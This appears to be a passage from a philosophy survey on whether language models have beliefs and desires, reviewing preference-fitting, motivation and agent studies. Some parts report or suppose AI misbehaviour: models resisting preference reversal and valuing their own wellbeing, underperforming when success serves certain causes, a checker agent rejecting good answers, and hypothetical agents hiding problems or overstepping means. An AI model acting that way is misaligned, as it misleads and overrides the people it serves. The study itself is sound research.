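Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Usually the explanations don't compete. Neurons firing in Sydney's brain can explain why her legs carried her to the refrigerator, but it is still true that she went because she thought there was beer in it. Likewise, Lewis's bicycle lock is still unlocked when we find that its slots are lined up. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a model has to explain why neurons don't rule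 them out in people.

A description of the mechanism sometimes makes talk of beliefs pointless. Bennett thought this was true of the thermostat, because one simple rule about temperature covers everything it does. But saying that a language model multiplies matrices gives us no reason to expect one output rather than another, because it would be true of any output. If we say that the model thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, we can expect it to recommend a test, take a bet at good odds and give a high probability. Someone who worked through all the multiplications could predict each answer exactly but might not notice why the answers go together.

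Similarly, a language model that predicts the next word may also reason and have beliefs. To continue "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it helps to work out what follows. Chalmers argued that true beliefs can also help with prediction, and Herrmann and Levinstein support this by comparing training to evolution. Evolution favored people who left more descendants, whether or not their beliefs were true, but people still came to believe many true things because doing so was useful.

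Critics also point to language models' silly mistakes. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his son says "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to asking people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", though they know it was Noah. Such mistakes show that someone can follow a familiar pattern despite knowing better, and it would take a great many of them to show that the person knew nothing.

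Grzankowski and colleagues concede that the argument from training is stronger against consciousness than against belief. People often write about what they feel, and a model trained on their writing could produce similar descriptions without feeling anything. For that reason, they are more willing to attribute beliefs than conscious experiences to language models.

### Belief without consciousness

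This matters for Schwitzgebel's theory, because the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to *feel*. If a language model feels nothing, it lacks this part of the pattern, however well it reasons about elephants on Jupiter. Schwitzgebel's term "belief*" allows us to leave consciousness aside. A creature believes* something if it has the dispositions to act and reason that go with believing it, whether or not it has any experiences. (Stich's "believes*" was a different idea.)

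The experiments are evidence about belief*, not experience. They support the claim that the more capable models believe* many things, such as that a certain patient is probably ill, but it is much less clear that small models do. For a functionalist, belief* may just be belief. Someone who thinks that believing also involves feeling will disagree, but both can still make the same predictions about whether the model will recommend a kidney test.

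## Whether language models have states that work as desires

A language model can show that it believes a shop's back door is locked just by answering questions, but to show that it wants something, it would have to try to bring it about. Suppose a model runs the shop's deliveries and can book couriers and send messages. If it wants a parcel to reach Mrs. Lee by Friday, it should book a courier, find another if the van breaks down, change the address if it learns that she has moved, and stop once she has the parcel.

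A state that works as a desire therefore has to move the system toward an outcome, keep doing so when the route changes, and combine with the system's beliefs to select the means. A belief about the door doesn't have to make the model act by itself. The rat experiments tested for desire in this sense. The rats stopped pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike, so their behavior depended on whether they still wanted the food. If the model went on booking couriers after Mrs. Lee had canceled her order, we would suspect that the word "parcel" had merely triggered the bookings.

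### Four things called a model's goal

People use the word "goal" for at least four things when they talk about language models, and they often mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

The *training objective* is the result that training adjusts a network's weights to produce, such as predicting the next word or getting high ratings. It explains how the network came to be as it is, but the finished network needn't want high ratings. Similarly, people may have evolved a sweet tooth because it helped them leave descendants, but a person can want dessert without wanting descendants. An *instruction* is what a user or developer writes in the prompt, such as "Get this parcel to Mrs. Lee by Friday". A *stated preference* is the model's answer when someone asks which of two things it would prefer. A state inside the system may also drive what it does, and only that state would work as a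 desire.

A language model's training objective, instructions and stated preferences can differ from one another, and its behavior may not match any of them. Suppose a company trained a model to give polite replies, a shop's owner tells it to use the cheapest courier, and the model says when asked that it prefers couriers with electric vans. If it then books whichever courier is at the top of the list, even after the owner shuffles the list, none of the three explains its bookings, and it may not have a desire for any particular kind of courier.

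### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Much of the evidence that models prefer some things to others comes from asking them to choose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They were asked about each pair repeatedly, and in both orders because a model might favor whichever option comes first.

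They then looked for a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the model tends to choose outcomes with higher numbers. To allow for inconsistent answers, they assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(*x*), with variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

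where Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 percent.

Suppose the options are a bicycle, a parrot and an umbrella, each with a variance of one half, so that the denominator is 1. The model chooses the parrot over the umbrella 84 percent of the time, which means their utilities differ by 1. It chooses the bicycle over the parrot 69 percent of the time, a difference of 0.5. If we set the umbrella at 0, the parrot is at 1 and the bicycle at 1.5. The model should then choose the bicycle over the umbrella about 93 percent of the time, because Φ(1.5) is about 0.93. If it does, a single scale describes all three choices. If it usually chooses the umbrella instead, its preferences are circular and no set of averages can fit them.

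A model that chose at random between each pair of three options would have circular preferences a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences less than 1 percent of the time in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

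The models' preferences about means also fit their preferences about ends. Suppose one situation has a 70 percent chance of leading to a good result and another has a 20 percent chance. If the good result is worth 10 and the bad one is worth 0, the situations should be worth 7 and 2. The larger models' utilities roughly followed this pattern when the probabilities were realistic, but not when the researchers substituted unrealistic ones.

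Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. It might deny these preferences if asked directly. Larger models were also less inclined to accept futures in which their preferences had been reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

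The results are good evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently, but a consistent ranking need not be a ranking by desire. A journalist could rank the same 500 outcomes by newsworthiness, and her ranking would rarely be circular either. Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities guide less restricted answers, with questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows that the ranking carries over from one kind of question to another, but the test didn't examine whether it guides actions other than answering questions.

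The researchers also trained probes that could predict a model's utilities from its activations. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a post on an online forum, such a probe may detect only what a task is about. If a model likes math problems, a probe that recognizes math problems will predict its preferences fairly well. The post proposes changing the context so that the model prefers other tasks. The probe should then stay accurate only if it had detected how much the model values a task, rather than the task's subject matter.

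### Offering a model what it says it prefers

If these rankings reflect desires, a model should work harder when good work would bring about something it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers first fitted utilities to each model's choices among outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving 1,000 people from a particular country, or adopting a certain policy. The fitted utilities predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back from the fitting.

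The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without being told what the sponsor had promised.

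A null result would mean little if the judges couldn't recognize better work, or if the models couldn't produce it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore also varied the prompt in other ways:

| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| Promising a high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Adding a plea to do well because the competition was important | 76.8% |
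| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising to fund a harmful cause instead of naming no cause | 40.5% |

So the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it, but offering the models what they said they preferred made no reliable difference. Larger gaps in utility didn't help. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

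Someone who thinks models have desires could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. A model that wants to save lives has a reason to write a better essay only if it thinks a better essay would save them. This reply is less convincing because the models' work got worse when the promises involved harmful causes, though they had no more reason to believe those promises.

That last effect is the study's closest example of acting on a desire, since the models seem to have held back when success would do harm. But they may only have reacted to harmful words in the prompt. Researchers could test this by telling a model that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause if its essay *loses*. A model that wanted to prevent the harm should then write a better essay, while one that was only reacting to the words should still write a worse one.

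The models might also have had a different desire, to give the user what she asked for. A plea for effort makes it clearer that she wants excellent work, while the sponsor's plans don't affect what she wants. A conscientious translator likewise does the same quality of work whichever charity her client supports. But the translator would probably try harder if 1,000 lives depended on it, and the models did not. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the fitted utilities don't work as desires in tasks like these, and much weaker evidence that the models want nothing.

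Preferences do seem to affect some other behavior. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether models act on their preferences without being told to. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Donation advice is itself a kind of stated preference, so we would expect this result if the rankings mostly govern what models recommend.

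*Value Leakage* (2026) is harder to explain in this way. In one of its experiments, models worked on a task that led to a donation, and how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Working longer for one cause than for another is much more like desire than recommending a cause is. Perhaps preferences influence whether a model continues but not how well it writes. People's desires may work like this too, since it is easier to work longer for a good cause than to write better for it.

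*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict what they would do in the last round of a game, when they had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would get for themselves. Errors about other players' money and the environment varied by game and model. So even when a choice is simple, a model's stated preferences may predict its behavior poorly.

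### Reported motivation, effort and performance

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models gave similar ratings when asked again. They tended to give high ratings to explaining computer code and low ones to repetitive tasks such as counting to a billion.

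The ratings correlated with overall performance, as judged by a language model, at between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on how and when the researchers asked for them. They therefore accounted for roughly 11 to 17 percent of the variation in performance. In a separate test, models had to pick one of two tasks to carry out. When they picked the same task both times, they had rated it 12 points higher on average than the other. The researchers stopped each model before it started the task, so its choice did not commit it to any work.

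Nahum and colleagues also added short messages to the tasks. Messages saying that effort was pointless or the task meaningless lowered the models' reported motivation and worsened their performance. Messages meant to motivate them, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, raised their reported motivation but had mixed effects on their performance. Presenting the money as a possible loss rather than a gain was more effective in four of the five models.

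Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, while Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences they measured don't motivate models. Their data conflict much less than their conclusions. Nahum and colleagues' correlations between motivation and performance compare different tasks. The category of a task accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the ratings models gave beforehand, and a model that gives counting to a billion a low rating will also do it badly because it is practically impossible. Difficulty could therefore explain both the rating and the performance. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome the model could bring about.

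In both studies, messages that were close to instructions had clear effects. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to try, and Zhou and Ackerman's plea was close to telling it to try harder. Promised rewards had weak or mixed effects. The threatened loss of money is an exception, though it may work by making the request sound more urgent.

There is also reason to doubt that the reports describe the models themselves. Nahum and colleagues asked some of 162 people how motivated a typical person would be to do certain tasks, and the rest how motivated a typical AI system would be. The models' ratings of their own motivation correlated at 0.47 with the answers about people and at 0.39 with the answers about AI systems. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they can't do. We would expect this if they had learned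 from human writing which activities people describe with enthusiasm.

### Agents that have to reach a goal

Tests on agents are more informative because an agent has to complete a task in several steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, could find its way to a goal square through grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time.

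When the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, the model did about as well as before, so it hadn't just learned to move right and down. In some grids a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time in these grids. Desires and beliefs are supposed to explain this kind of behavior, since fetching the key makes sense only as a means to getting through the door.

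The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67 percent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key.

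The model's tendency to go after the useless key resembles a habit more than a desire to reach the goal. The prompt had explained what keys do, and in stories and games a key is usually worth having. The habit interfered with the model's pursuit of the goal but rarely stopped the model from reaching it.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to look for the goal inside the model. They recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves mostly fitted this map, even where the map was inaccurate. This evidence helps because behavior alone can be ambiguous. An agent that fails to reach a square may not be after it or may be wrong about where it is, and an agent that does reach it may have gone there in pursuit of another goal.

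Longer tasks give an agent more chances to lose track of its goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes *goal drift*, in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall goal. For example, when several agents share a task, an agent assigned to check answers may check so thoroughly that it keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, and the task doesn't get done.

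An agent can also be too persistent. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a version of a fishing game in which players can stay with their current goal or switch to a better one. People tend to stay with a goal long after they should have switched, and GPT-5 did so even more. Most of the models differed from the human average. Persistence is therefore evidence of desire only if it responds to what the agent knows. Someone who wants a full net should keep fishing when it rains but switch to other fish when those become easier to catch.

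### Representation without settled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have internal representations of the world but that it remains open whether they have robust dispositions to act. On their view, a model's activations meet the conditions that leading theories set for representation. The activations carry information about the world, help produce the model's output, support sensible reasoning, share some of the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process, namely training.

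Beliefs and desires require more than representing the world. On Stalnaker's account, for example, they are dispositions to act. A model could represent the world in great detail and still act too haphazardly for any goal to explain its behavior.

Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that a model can't act because it only produces text. They reply that some models control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by writing could still want things. Coding agents clearly act through text. They divide a large task into parts, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. The natural explanation is that such an agent wants the program to work and has beliefs about what is wrong with it.

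Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless give three reasons for caution about agents. A user sets the agent's goal, the agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one, and the tendencies it learns in training depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

It shouldn't matter much that the goal comes from a user. If Sydney's roommate asks her to bring back some milk, Sydney may then want to, and the desire is hers even though the idea came from her roommate. A lack of memory also seems compatible with desire, since Sydney's desire for a beer may last only ten minutes. Some agents, like those in Smallville, keep memories from one day to the next.

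Dependence on wording is a more serious problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the greatest threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to say what it was trying to achieve. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a different agent, so that one agent wants to win at chess while another, running on the same model, wants to write a good poem. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different behavior.

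The suggestion to treat each session as a separate agent works for chess and poetry, because the user's request explains why the goals differ. Bennett required that an animal's basic desires change only slowly or for reasons we can observe, and a new request is such a reason. But if a misplaced comma or a rewording of the same request makes a coding agent pursue a different result, we have no such reason, and treating each session as a separate agent only gives us many agents with unexplained desires.

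The suggestion about pleasing the user has a different weakness. Almost any output could count as an attempt to please someone. To test the suggestion, researchers would need cases in which pleasing the user and completing her task require different actions. For example, a coding agent might discover that a program can't work as the user designed it. Reporting the problem would serve her goal but might annoy her. If the agent instead hides the problem behind a reassuring message, it is more likely trying to please her.

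Goldstein and Levinstein think these questions will be easier to settle for people who identify desires by inner representations than for those who use patterns of behavior, because researchers can examine everything inside a model. People who look for representations would still have to show that the representation of a goal steadily guides what the model does. The probes in the grid experiment show where the model took the goal square to be, but researchers would need another experiment to show that changing this representation sends the model to a different square.

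### What the goal belongs to

Suppose a language model is playing chess in two conversations at once, as White in one and Black in the other. If the desire to win belongs to the network, then the network wants White to win one game and Black to win the other. These desires are consistent, but it would be odd to say that a network playing in thousands of conversations has thousands of opposing desires that never affect one another. The desire might instead belong to the character the network is playing, or to the agent made up of the network and its prompt, memory and tools. It is also possible that nothing has the desire.

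In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) compares three ways of thinking about such cases: *mindless machines*, *mere roleplayers* and *minimal cognitive agents*.

On the view that models are mindless machines, nothing in the chess example wants to win. Like Grzankowski and colleagues, Shevlin isn't persuaded by the argument that models only multiply matrices. He takes more seriously the argument that a model trained on human writing will say "I want" whether or not it wants anything. On this argument, the training already explains why the model says so, and attributing a desire to it would add nothing to the explanation.

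This is a very good reason to distrust what models say about their own desires. It is a weaker reason to discount what agents do. A skeptic can add that human writing also describes people getting things done, and that the delivery agent copies this pattern too. But if the agent finds a new courier in circumstances that nobody has written about, it has done what a functionalist expects a desire to make it do, wherever it learned to do this.

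Shevlin also distinguishes *deep* mental states, which require a particular kind of mechanism, from *shallow* ones, which don't. Some people report having no mental images but can still work out whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. We say they do the task without imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of imagery, which suggests that imagery is a deep state. Shevlin thinks nausea is deep as well, while belief and desire are relatively shallow. A philosopher who thinks that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it happens will disagree about desire, and will have more reason to see a chess-playing model as mindless.

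On the view that models are mere roleplayers, the character a model plays wants to win in the way that Hamlet wants revenge. This view fits some cases well. Anthropic once had its model Claude run a vending machine business in its offices under the name Claudius. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so it could not do this. We can make sense of the message by saying that the character intended to deliver the goods, without supposing that anything in the computer really had that intention.

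Shevlin's main objection is that a role normally has an actor. When an improviser plays an angry customer, she only pretends to be angry, but she really intends to seem angry, and that intention explains what the customer says. If no actor is playing the model's characters, we need another explanation of why they make sense.

One possible answer is that a model combines pieces of human writing into a character that no one is playing. The Surrealists played a similar game, in which each person added to a story after seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result could be understandable although nobody had intended it. Shevlin thinks this answer is plausible for models that have only been pretrained, which drift from one voice to another. It is less plausible for an assistant that keeps the same character, takes in new information and works with other agents.

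Shevlin finds some appeal in the view that language models are minimal cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He imagines that we meet aliens who have cities and art but none of our emotions or bodily sensations. We would need new words for much of their psychology, but we could hardly make sense of what they did without saying that they believed and wanted things. He suggests that states can be more or less like human beliefs in several respects, such as how they respond to evidence and how freely they combine in reasoning. He doesn't claim that models have beliefs and desires in the full human sense.

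This is the best framework for an agent that changes its means to reach the same end, but it doesn't specify which parts make up the agent. We could find out by changing one part at a time. Suppose an engineer replaces the language model in the office agent with another company's model and leaves the goal file alone. If the agent keeps ordering coffee, the goal belongs to the agent and not to either network. Suppose she then gives the original network a different file and a different job. If it still does worse work whenever success would fund something harmful, that tendency comes from its training and would appear in any agent built on it.

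A character's goal should disappear when the role ends. Gemini stopped guarding the White House documents once it learned that it could stop pretending. While the role lasts, though, a character's goal may have effects outside the fiction, which Hamlet's can't. If a model playing a ruthless shopkeeper has the tools to run a real shop, and uses them to cancel a rival's deliveries by whatever means are available, the shopkeeper's goal works as a desire during that time.
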